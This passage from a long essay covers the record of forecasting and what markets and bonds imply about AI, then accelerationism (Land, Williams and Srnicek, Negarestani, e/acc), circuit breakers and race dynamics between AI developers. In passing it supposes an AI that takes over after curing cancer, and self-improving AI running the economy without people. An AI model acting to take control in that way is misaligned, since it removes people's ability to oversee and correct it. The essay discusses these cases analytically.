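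A good record on ordinary questions may also be a poor guide to how well someone can forecast an unprecedented disaster. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5 percent on average, while the other forecasters put it at 13 percent. No attack came, so the specialists scored better. If one had come by 2007, the specialists' score on the war questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Because history happens only once, nobody can tell from this result whether the specialists judged the danger correctly or were lucky.

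### Long-range technology forecasts

Technology forecasts from past decades are hard to score. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), says that people on both sides of the debate mostly pick examples that suit them. Many old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong, and others depend on figures that nobody kept. Some hold up well, such as a 1980 forecast quoted in the paper that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which was only about 4 percent too high. But population changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

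In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. The technology planner Richard Albright later asked a panel to judge the list, and it found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, compared with about 80 percent of those in computing and communications. Forecasters in that field could rely on decades of steadily falling costs.

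Carie Fye and colleagues scored a broader collection of technology forecasts in 2013. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. The forecasters were about as likely to date a technology's arrival too late as too early.

Kurzweil's predictions were also less accurate the further ahead he looked. In 1999 he published long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, rated about 42 percent of the predictions for 2009 true or mostly true, but only about a quarter of those for 2019. Kurzweil was better at predicting what engineers could build than how people would use it. Many of his failed predictions described inventions that existed by the deadline but that few people used.

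### The 2022 tournament and the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. The institute has since scored 38 of the 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI has since achieved.

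| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given the four results less than a 10 percent chance, and the experts had given them about 25 percent. The four errors are related, since anyone who underestimated large language models would have made all of them. Still, the progress of these models was important to foresee, and the superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records, underestimated it more than the experts did.

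The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. So assuming that progress will be faster than predicted is not a reliable way to correct technology forecasts.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Individually, superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The group's median forecast was much better than a typical member's, but did not beat the trend rule. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events.

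The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term warnings to trust, but it found almost no correlation between people's accuracy so far and their estimates of the risk to humanity by 2100. The two groups also debated for four months, with rewards for persuasive arguments, but neither changed the other's mind much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

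### What interest rates should reveal

Investors who buy thirty-year bonds stake large sums on the distant future. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that an approaching AI transformation should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later, and none if they expect to be dead, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

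In the simplest version of the theory,

real interest rate = impatience + (γ × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent and γ is 1, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define a successful AI transformation, gives a rate of 31 percent.

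Investors who are unsure would move rates much less. A bond that pays $1,000 in thirty years, after inflation, and normally yields 2 percent sells for $552. If investors see a 10 percent chance that the money will be useless by then, because everyone has died or goods have become free, the price falls by 10 percent, to $497, and the yield rises only to 2.4 percent. A 25 percent chance raises the yield to 3 percent, and a 50 percent chance to 4.4 percent.

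Long-term interest rates contain some information about future growth. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But inflation-linked bonds, which are used to measure real rates, are fairly new, so the data cover only a few separate twenty-year periods.

In the forum post that first set out the idea, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly wrong. Low rates alone don't show which is true, and someone confident that AI will arrive soon could treat them as a chance to make money.

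### How bonds have reacted to AI

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks, although in the simple theory news of faster progress should raise them. The fall was concentrated around 17 of these releases, after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

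The statistical evidence is moderately strong. Andrews and Farboodi calculated the probability of such large movements if the releases had no effect, allowing for the number of bonds they tested. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the probability was 4 percent by one method and 8 percent by another. For 30 days on either side, it was 13 and 15 percent.

If the simple theory is right, each release made investors expect slightly slower growth, or a smaller chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. That seems an odd reaction to better AI, and economists have suggested others:

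- AI may make shareowners richer while workers fear for their wages and save more. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.
- Faster growth would bring in more taxes and make government debt safer, which is the explanation favoured by Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.
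- The type of release may matter. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Dan Björkegren found that yields fell around releases that companies kept on their own servers but rose around models that anyone could download.

Maresca's earlier model had the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete to own wealth before AI arrives, and interest rates rise well in advance. If expecting AI can push rates either way, nobody can infer from interest rates alone when it will arrive.

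The yield on the ten-year American government bond rose sharply in 2026, reaching 5.34 percent by October, the highest since 2002, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed in September that most of the increase was in real rates. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields to AI, and about 70 percent of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity. By their figures, expected growth from AI explains about 14 percent of the rise.

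Much of the rest may come from borrowing. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, while governments also borrowed heavily. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government borrowing. Long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell in early November, although they should have dropped if AI had been keeping them high. One week is a small test, but it shows how hard it is to infer a forecast of AI from a price that also reflects wars, deficits and central banks.

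### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a particular event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract costs 30 cents, anyone who thinks the event has a 50 percent chance expects to profit by buying, and their purchases push the price up. The price is therefore a rough estimate of the event's probability, and people with relevant knowledge have a reason to reveal it by trading.

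Prediction markets have done well on elections. A study compared prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004, and the market was closer to the result 74 percent of the time. But markets are not always more accurate than other ways of pooling opinion. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 volunteers in the IARPA tournament either to trade or to state probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities, but less accurate than an average that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records.

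Markets have more trouble forecasting distant events because traders have to lock up their money. Suppose a contract on an event twenty years away costs 50 cents, and a trader is sure it should cost 60. She can expect a 20 percent gain over the whole period, but a safe investment paying 4 percent a year would more than double her money, so she has no reason to correct the price. Market operators can solve this problem by paying interest on the stakes, but they cannot make it worthwhile to bet on human extinction, because nobody who won the bet could collect.

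### Futarchy

Hanson, the economist who doubted Vinge's intelligence explosion, has proposed using such markets to make government policy. He calls the system futarchy and sums it up as "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters elect representatives, who define a measure of national welfare. For each proposed policy, traders bet on what welfare will be if the government adopts it and on what it will be if the government does not. If the market price for welfare with the policy is clearly higher than the price without it, the policy becomes law. The market operator then refunds all bets on the option not chosen.

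The system would sensibly let citizens decide what they want from technology and let people willing to risk money on their knowledge decide how to get it. The main objection, a serious one, is that the prices may show which policies go along with good outcomes, not which cause them.

Suppose a government is considering emergency limits on AI, and there is a 50 percent chance that current systems are dangerous. On a welfare scale of 0 to 100, the outcomes are:

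| | With limits | Without limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 60 | 40 |
| AI is safe | 95 | 100 |
| Average | 77.5 | 70 |

The limits are worth having because they raise welfare by 7.5 points on average. Now suppose officials will see secret test results before they decide, and will impose limits 90 percent of the time if AI is dangerous but only 10 percent of the time if it is safe. Traders know this, so they would take limits as a sign that AI is probably dangerous, and they price welfare at 63.5 with limits and 94 without them. Anyone who read the difference in prices as the effect of the limits would conclude that they lower welfare by 30.5 points.

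Hanson proposes having the prices determine the decision and letting officials trade on what they know. If the decision depends only on information already in the prices, traders learn nothing new from it. This removes most of the problem in the example, though some can remain when traders hold private information, because each can infer from a policy's adoption what the others knew. A more thorough remedy is to decide a few cases by lottery and settle only the bets on those, since a random choice cannot be a sign of hidden danger. That could work for a thousand small road schemes, but few people would want to decide at random whether a company may release a superintelligence.

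### Predicting an event and judging a policy

Forecasters have shown skill over very different periods.

| Method | Where it has shown skill | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | Politics and economics, slightly better than chance | 1 to 5 years |
| Selected forecasters, pooled | World events | A month to a year |
| Nuclear specialists | Which countries would build weapons | Up to 25 years |
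| Extending trends | Computing and communications | Sometimes decades |
| Prediction markets | Elections and other well-defined events | Usually under a year |
| Long-term real interest rates | Economic growth, from limited data | 10 to 20 years |

The evidence supports Popper's doubts about detailed long-range prediction. People who plan around a particular date for superintelligence should expect to be wrong, whether the date is early or late. The evidence does not show that markets foresee new technologies better than carefully pooled human judgment does.

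Even with a good forecast, a government may not know what to do. One of Tetlock's forecasters correctly expected in 1997 that Middle Eastern countries would find it hard to build nuclear weapons, partly because Israel and the United States were watching. The forecast depended partly on this monitoring, so a government that stopped watching because of the forecast would have made it less likely to come true.

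Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people forecasting whether North Korea will have nuclear weapons in ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20 percent chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90 percent chance of building them. The other thinks it has a 90 percent chance of surviving but only a 20 percent chance of building them if it does. Both therefore forecast 18 percent, and a forecasting tournament would give them the same score. But if another country is deciding whether to prop up the regime, the first forecaster would warn that doing so raises the risk to 90 percent, while the second would say it barely changes the risk.

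Governments can sometimes find out which forecaster is right by trying a policy in some places and not in others. They cannot do that with a worldwide decision about superintelligence, so they would have to rely more on understanding how the technology works and less on anyone's forecasting record.

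## Is capitalism itself in control of technology?

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks nobody can carry out a policy on superintelligence in time for it to be useful. He argues that the growth of capitalism drives technology, that people have never controlled this growth, and that they now have too little time left to start. He developed these ideas at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, in a group that mixed philosophy with cybernetics, rave music and science fiction. He later moved to Shanghai, and his politics shifted far to the right.

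Land is the best-known accelerationist. Accelerationists think people should speed up technological and capitalist change, or cannot help doing so. They disagree about whether people can choose its direction as well as its speed.

### Thermostats and runaway loops

Land's argument depends on the difference between negative and positive feedback. Negative feedback cancels a change. When a room gets too cold, a thermostat turns the heating on, then turns it off once the room is warm enough. Positive feedback enlarges a change. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up the speaker's sound, which comes out louder and enters the microphone again, until the system howls.

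A thermostat that halves its error every ten minutes reduces an 8-degree error to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If a loop instead increased the error by half each round, the 8 degrees would grow to 12, then 18, then 27.

Land thinks commerce and industry form a positive feedback loop. Companies sell goods at a profit and spend the profit on better machines, which make more goods at lower cost and so bring in more profit. Land's essay *Teleoplexy* (Urbanomic) defines acceleration as "the time-structure of capital accumulation". He borrowed the idea of roundabout production from the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk. In roundabout production, people consume less now so they can build tools and produce more later. A village that eats less this year while some of its people build a mill will have more flour next year. Because saving and toolmaking are parts of one process, Land sees little point in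 separating technology from economics.

Most runaway loops soon hit a limit. Audio feedback gets no louder than the amplifier allows, and a bubble in house prices bursts. In a passage quoted by the writer Amy Ireland (2017), Land distinguishes these short runaways from long ones, in which the system keeps redesigning itself. Factories replaced water wheels with steam engines and steam engines with electric motors, so reaching the limits of one source of power did not end industrial growth. This partly answers people like Benford, who expected some kind of drag to prevent a singularity. The drag on one method may not apply to the next, though there may not always be another method.

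### A host, not a master

In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017, reprinted on the blog Obsolete Capitalism), Land warns readers to make up their minds quickly. He argues that the loop becomes more autonomous as it tightens, because it relies less on anything outside itself. He thinks its only purpose is to keep growing, and he calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master."

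Ireland explains that Land has in mind something like what biologists call teleonomy, behaviour that looks purposeful although nobody planned it, as when a plant grows towards the light. Land's account therefore does not require capital to have thoughts or wishes. People first build machines to get things they want. But a company that spends its profits on anything other than better machines risks falling behind, so on Land's account, satisfying customers gradually becomes a way to pay for the next machine. Ireland compares this with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which machines "serve that they may rule".

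For now, the loop depends on people to design, build and buy the machines. If AI could do all of that, the loop could continue without people, which is why they are only a temporary host. Land's singularity therefore looks much like the intelligence explosion, except that he thinks it began with industrial capitalism rather than in a laboratory.

Land separately argues that the time available for decisions is undergoing "systematic compression" as technology speeds up, even though people assume they will always have as long to think as they had in the past. By the time a society agrees that it must act, acting will take too long. He suspects that public debate about acceleration is starting "just in time to be too late".

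The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI models, which the original proposal had not covered.

Land offers no plan for avoiding this. He thinks the only way to deal with the process is to go further into it, and he expects calls for action to come far too late.

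### Can people keep the technology and change its direction?

In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2013), the political theorists Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek accept Land's view that technology can transform society, but they think he "confuses speed with acceleration". In their view, capitalism rushes ahead without ever changing course. The economist John Maynard Keynes forecast a three-hour working day in 1930, but they write that work has instead spread into people's free time, while companies fight over patents and sell slightly better gadgets. They conclude that capitalism now holds technology back as well as driving it.

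Williams and Srnicek want to keep the factories, delivery networks and software that capitalism built and "repurpose" them for common ends. They define democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", and think it needs both central planning and looser networks of people who improvise. They concede that nobody can predict the exact results of an action, but think people can estimate the likely range and adjust as they go. Hayek would have doubted that planners could collect the knowledge to do even this.

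Their favourite example is Project Cybersyn, which the Chilean government began in 1971. Telex machines sent production figures from state-owned factories to Santiago, where a computer checked them for signs of trouble. The system helped the government keep supplies moving during a truck owners' strike in 1972, but a military coup ended it the following year. Cybersyn showed that a government could use factory data in an emergency, but it did not run long enough to show whether it could manage an economy better than markets do.

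David Cunningham, in *A Marxist heresy?*, objects that Williams and Srnicek confuse speeding technology up with steering it. He argues that they are really proposing to use technology for different purposes, which might often require slowing it down. He also asks who is supposed to carry out this proposal. Karl Marx expected the working class to take over the machines, but Williams and Srnicek admit in their manifesto that no unified working class exists, and they say little about how to create one. The artist Patricia Reed remarked that the manifesto would have attracted much less attention under an accurate title about redesigning institutions.

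Land objected more fundamentally that the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration is "wholly artificial", because anything that can consistently speed up society is capital by nature. If that is a definition, it proves very little. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961, under state planning. If Soviet rocketry counts as capital because it accelerated technology, then "capital" no longer means markets or private owners, and Williams and Srnicek could accept Land's claim and keep their whole programme.

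Land could reply that the Soviet economy later stagnated, so it failed to accelerate society consistently. His claim would then be a historical one, which evidence could support or undermine. The Soviet record would support it to some extent but would not show that every alternative to private ownership must fail in the same way.

### Does winning prove anything?

In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani objects to inferring what should succeed from what does succeed. Markets select some companies and technologies over others, but he argues that "selection is not justification". A company may survive because its product is better, because it has a monopoly, or because it got lucky, and no one can tell which from its survival alone.

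Negarestani also denies that prices can settle what people ought to do. "Price is a signal, not a reason," he writes. In Hayek's example, the can maker learns from a higher price that tin is scarce, but not whether the mine used forced labour or whether cans matter more than solder.

Land also argued that if everything people want requires a superintelligent machine, then they really want the machine. Negarestani answered that he needs oxygen to write, but that this does not make oxygen his goal. People who want a cure for cancer may need powerful AI to find one, but they can still object to an AI that finds it and then takes over.

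These are good replies to Land's enthusiasm, but they do not refute his forecast. Somebody could agree that winning proves nothing about what is right and still think that nobody can stop the winners. Negarestani's answer to the forecast draws on the Russian revolutionary and scientist Alexander Bogdanov, who pointed out that selection depends on the environment, which people can change. American sulphur dioxide permits, for example, made it profitable for power plants to cut pollution.

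Negarestani accepts that thinking cannot control some processes once they have started. He compares thinking to designing a vehicle's steering gear rather than turning the wheel. He wants institutions that let people challenge decisions, find mistakes and repair the damage. He says much less about how such institutions could keep up with a technology that changes faster than they can meet to discuss it.

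### Accelerationism in Silicon Valley

Some of Land's ideas reached the technology industry through effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022. One founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos. The movement's early texts argued that physics favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, and that people should assist this tendency by developing AI quickly. *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) describes the aim as spreading human consciousness, or whatever replaces it, throughout the universe. Noys, who coined the word "accelerationism" as a critic, thinks the corporate version shows how durable the right-wing form of accelerationism has been.

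The appeal to physics does not work. A civilisation that takes fifty years to develop superintelligence obeys the laws of thermodynamics just as well as one that takes five. Even if those laws made large, energy-hungry civilisations more likely, people would still have to decide whether they wanted one.

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which brought similar ideas to a wider audience. He credited Land with the idea of a "techno-capital machine" that produces endless growth, and used Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge to defend markets. But he rejected the view that people are only hosts, writing that they will always be "masters of technology, not mastered by technology". He defined accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technological development.

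This combination seems odd, because a machine that runs by itself should not need anyone to push it. Early singularity advocates faced the same difficulty when they called the singularity inevitable and then asked for volunteers. Andreessen could say that markets drive technology forward unless governments get in the way, so accelerating deliberately means removing obstacles. But then governments must be able to slow technology down. He also wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, which could happen only if somebody could slow it down.

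Andreessen's spending also suggests that he thinks laws matter. In 2025 his firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation of AI. Investors would have little reason to pay for this if laws could not constrain capital.

Also in 2025, a study of Andreessen's manifesto and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warnings found technological determinism in both. This is plausible as a description of how they think technology affects society. Andreessen expects it to bring abundance and the institute expects superintelligence to bring extinction, and both leave people little say in the result once the technology exists. But neither treats its development as inevitable. The institute wants a treaty to prevent superintelligence, and Andreessen thinks such restrictions would be harmful enough to be worth fighting.

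### Is technology a system with its own dynamics?

The geologist Peter Haff reached a conclusion similar to Land's without holding capitalism responsible. In papers from 2014, he argued that roads, power grids, factories, computers, companies and governments form a "technosphere", a worldwide system that develops largely independently of human intentions. People are essential parts of it, but most cannot significantly influence its large components. One of his rules is that a person cannot control a technological system that can behave in more ways than the person can.

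That rule is too strong if control means keeping one important thing within limits. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, yet it controls the temperature of a room whose air contains more molecules than anyone could track. It works because it responds only to the temperature. A limit on the size of AI training runs could work the same way.

Another, more reassuring rule of Haff's is that the technosphere has to provide most people with conditions in which they can survive and work, because it cannot run without them. But this protection lasts only as long as the system needs human labour. If self-improving AI could maintain the power grid and the factories, the technosphere could keep working without providing for anybody. Haff's rule therefore gives even people who reject Land's account of capitalism a reason to worry about his idea of a "temporary" host.

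In 2017 the Earth-system scientists Jonathan Donges, Wolfgang Lucht and colleagues called Haff's position extreme. They proposed that technology and society coevolve, each changing the conditions under which the other develops. Cars, for example, let people move to suburbs, where they voted for more roads. Voters also supported rules on seat belts and exhaust fumes, and manufacturers redesigned their cars to comply.

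The coevolutionary view fits this history better than the idea that influence runs only one way, but it does not show that people have enough influence to prevent a disaster. For example, a society might make its cars safer for decades and still be unable to do without them.

### Does feedback mean that nobody is in control?

A nuclear reactor is a positive feedback loop that people control. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Yudkowsky compared an intelligence explosion to this chain reaction. Operators use rods that absorb neutrons to keep the reaction steady, so that each split causes one more on average.

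They can do this because a small fraction of the neutrons, less than 1 percent, appear late, some many seconds after the atom splits. Suppose each round of splitting is 0.1 percent larger than the last. In a typical reactor, the delay limits the rise in power to about 1 percent a second, which leaves time to move the rods. If every neutron appeared at once, power could rise about 22,000-fold in a second. The reaction would feed itself in both cases, but people could control only the slower one.

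So to conclude from feedback that capitalism is autonomous, Land must also show that people lack either the means or the time to intervene. Governments can intervene at many points in the loop he describes. A company can reinvest its profits only if it owns them, and courts and police protect that ownership. Central banks manage the money, judges enforce contracts, and the law limits shareholders' losses to what they invested.

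Even an ordinary tax can greatly weaken the feedback loop, though the feedback stays positive. A fund that earns 10 percent a year and reinvests everything becomes about 117 times larger in fifty years. If a tax takes 30 percent of each year's profit, the fund grows at 7 percent a year and becomes only about 29 times larger. Legislators could also tax some uses of the money more heavily than others to influence what companies build.

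Land once acknowledged how much governments matter. According to roselyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, Land wrote in his early book on the philosopher Georges Bataille that capitalism had never existed as an "achieved system", because political intervention had always restrained competition. If that was true of all earlier history, Land needs to explain what has changed since.

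China fascinates Land, but it is a difficult case for him. Its economy has grown enormously since the late 1970s under a government that has kept the power to overrule investors. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the finance company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due to happen. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in core school subjects, which destroyed most of a very large industry. These decisions may have been unwise, but they show that a state can encourage capital to grow and still decide where it may go.

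Land's defenders can reply that governments also depend on capital, for tax revenue, jobs and weapons. A country that restricts its companies may lose ground to one that does not, and this competition could make every government reluctant to use its powers. The argument is serious, but it concerns rivalry between states, and an agreement between them would weaken it. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land, credits him with following real tendencies in capitalism, but finds contradictions that give good reason to doubt that capital is breaking free of people.

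### Can rules made in advance save time?

Financial markets are a hard test of Land's argument about time. Computers trade shares in fractions of a second, and the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, quoted in *A Marxist heresy?*, thinks nation-states have become too slow to steer such markets. Stock exchanges have partly solved this problem by deciding beforehand what will happen in a crash.

American exchanges introduced "circuit breakers" after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again if the fall reaches 13 percent, and ends for the day at 20 percent. The first two limits do not apply late in the afternoon. The 7 percent rule automatically stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

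A much shorter pause can also help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the worst point, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

But a badly designed rule can make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 percent. Because the limits were so close together, a 5 percent fall gave investors a reason to sell before the market closed. The rules shut the market on two of their first four days, once within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended them.

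A circuit breaker for AI would be harder to design. An exchange has an obvious number to watch, it can stop the trades that pass through its own computers, and a 15-minute pause does little harm. Researchers disagree about how to measure dangerous progress in AI, and no organisation controls all the computers that could be used for it. A pause might have to last months or years, and any company that ignored it could take the lead.

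The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose is meant to solve some of these problems by setting a limit on computation and monitoring chips. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research is also a kind of advance trigger, though it is part of the company's own policy. In either case, somebody would still have to decide what to do during the pause and when to end it.

Rules made in advance therefore weaken Land's argument without defeating it. People can decide how to respond before events begin, even if the events then move too fast for them to respond to each one. But they have to decide with less information, so they would need to accept some false alarms.

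### What would count against Land?

Land could explain away almost any evidence against his view. If a government blocks a profitable technology, he can call it a temporary delay, and if the technology returns fifty years later, he can say that capital won in the end. To make a testable prediction, he would have to say how long such delays can last. A profitable technology that many countries kept out of use for generations would then count against his view, while bans that failed as soon as somebody could profit from breaking them would support it.

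If the loop Land describes keeps feeding itself more strongly, economic growth should have sped up. Instead, world output grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1960s but only about 3 percent a year in the 2010s. If governments caused the slowdown, they have more power than Land allows. If good ideas became harder to find, as Thorstad argues, then the loop depends on ideas that reinvesting profits cannot reliably supply. Land could answer that self-improving AI will supply them, and the faster progress at Anthropic is some evidence for this. But his forecast would then depend on AI research, whose speed governments and companies may still be able to influence.

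His argument about time leads to a clearer prediction, that institutions will keep falling further behind technology whatever they do. This prediction would be wrong if rules written in advance kept working as AI got faster, or if governments slowed AI enough to keep up with it.

Even a failure to keep up might not prove Land right, because belief in his theory could help cause that failure. Ireland describes accelerationism as an example of "hyperstition", an idea that helps to make itself true. If officials believed they were already too late, they might stop preparing rules while there was still time to make them, and the result would look just like the paralysis Land predicted.

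## Does competition leave anyone free to hold back?

A government that rejected Land's theory and prepared early might still feel unable to slow AI down, because it could lose to a rival country if it held back alone. Vinge made this argument in 1993. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat from superhuman machines and was "in deadly fear of it". Advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages, he wrote, that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

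He used the same reasoning against building safety rules into the machines. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would prefer the unrestricted version.

Vinge's argument works well against a ban in one country. It is weaker against a worldwide ban, because "someone else" would then have to be a secret project or a government that violated the ban. Whether cheating would be worthwhile depends on how soon other governments would notice and what they could do about it, and Vinge discussed neither.

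### Moloch and the fish farmers

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described many situations in which competition pushes people into a result none of them wants. He named the pattern after Moloch, the god of child sacrifice who appears in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl".

In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. An owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every other owner has the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, their profits fall back to zero.

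An owner who keeps his filter on out of principle still ends up in a filthy lake, and because he pays $300 a month for the filter, he goes out of business before the others do. Once one competitor gains an advantage by giving up something everybody values, the rest have to give it up too or be replaced by people who will. AI developers, for example, could give up the months they spend testing a model before releasing it.

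Alexander gave three reasons why competition has not already made life much worse. People sometimes have resources to spare, physical limits rule out some kinds of exploitation, and businesses often profit by giving people what they want. He thought technology could wear away all three protections, and he trusted only coordination to keep life from getting worse. He hoped a superintelligence with human values would do the coordinating.

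*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and argues that the outcome would change if they were only 95 percent selfish. That change would not save the lake. An owner who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 owners $999 in total, so he would leave it on only if he valued their money at about 30 percent of his own or more.

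The reply works better for AI, because so many people share the risk. In the earlier example of a company worth $1 trillion whose AI had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected cost to the world was $80 trillion. Owners who cared about other people's losses just 5 percent as much as their own would count $4 trillion of that cost, four times what the company is worth. But competition can also change who makes the decision, because a board can replace a chief executive who refuses on moral grounds with someone willing to go ahead.

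### Did anyone choose farming?

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy run by computer copies of human minds. When he gave talks about it, listeners often asked how such a future could come about if most people would not want it. In *No One Rules The World*, he replies that they treat history as a kind of average of everyone's wishes and expect a revolution to correct anything most people dislike. But revolutions are rare and often fail, and the present world has many features that majorities dislike. He writes that "no one has been driving the tech train" and that new technology has mostly appeared whenever somebody somewhere wanted it enough.

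Farming may be the largest example. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers. But their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. The writer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

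The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out a general theory of this kind of selection, which he called military-economic adaptationism, in a 2015 article, "On Technological Determinism". Societies can organise themselves in many ways, but those that use technology to become richer and stronger tend to displace the others, or frighten them into copying. For example, after American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854, its rulers built railways, factories and a conscript army within a few decades.

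Dafoe's theory allows for choice on a smaller scale. A town can keep cars out of its centre without being conquered. Even whole countries can put themselves at a disadvantage, at least for a while. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer.

He thinks such freedom may be temporary. Countries can afford costly choices now because they are far richer than survival requires, and technology changes too fast for the most competitive way of running a society to spread everywhere. If growth eventually stopped, both protections could disappear.

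But farming is weak evidence about what governments can do today. Stone Age bands could not reach a worldwide agreement, whereas modern governments can at least negotiate one. Assadi lists three things that could keep competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or defences so good that a country could safely ignore its rivals. Suppose someone gives each of these a 60 percent chance, assuming that the others have failed. The chance that nothing restrains competition is then 6.4 percent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). To bring it below 1 percent, each would need a chance of nearly 80 percent.

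### A game with two developers

A small game shows when an agreement can work. Two AI developers each decide whether to pause or race. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 | 1 |

The two developers face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather pause together, for a payoff of 3 each, than race together, for a payoff of 1 each. But each gets 1 more by racing, whatever the other does. If they choose only once and cannot commit to pausing, both race.

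Penalties can change the result. A competitor gains 1 by racing against a rival who pauses, so an expected penalty above 1 makes pausing the better choice in that case. The penalty itself has to be above 2 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and above 10 if they catch one in ten.

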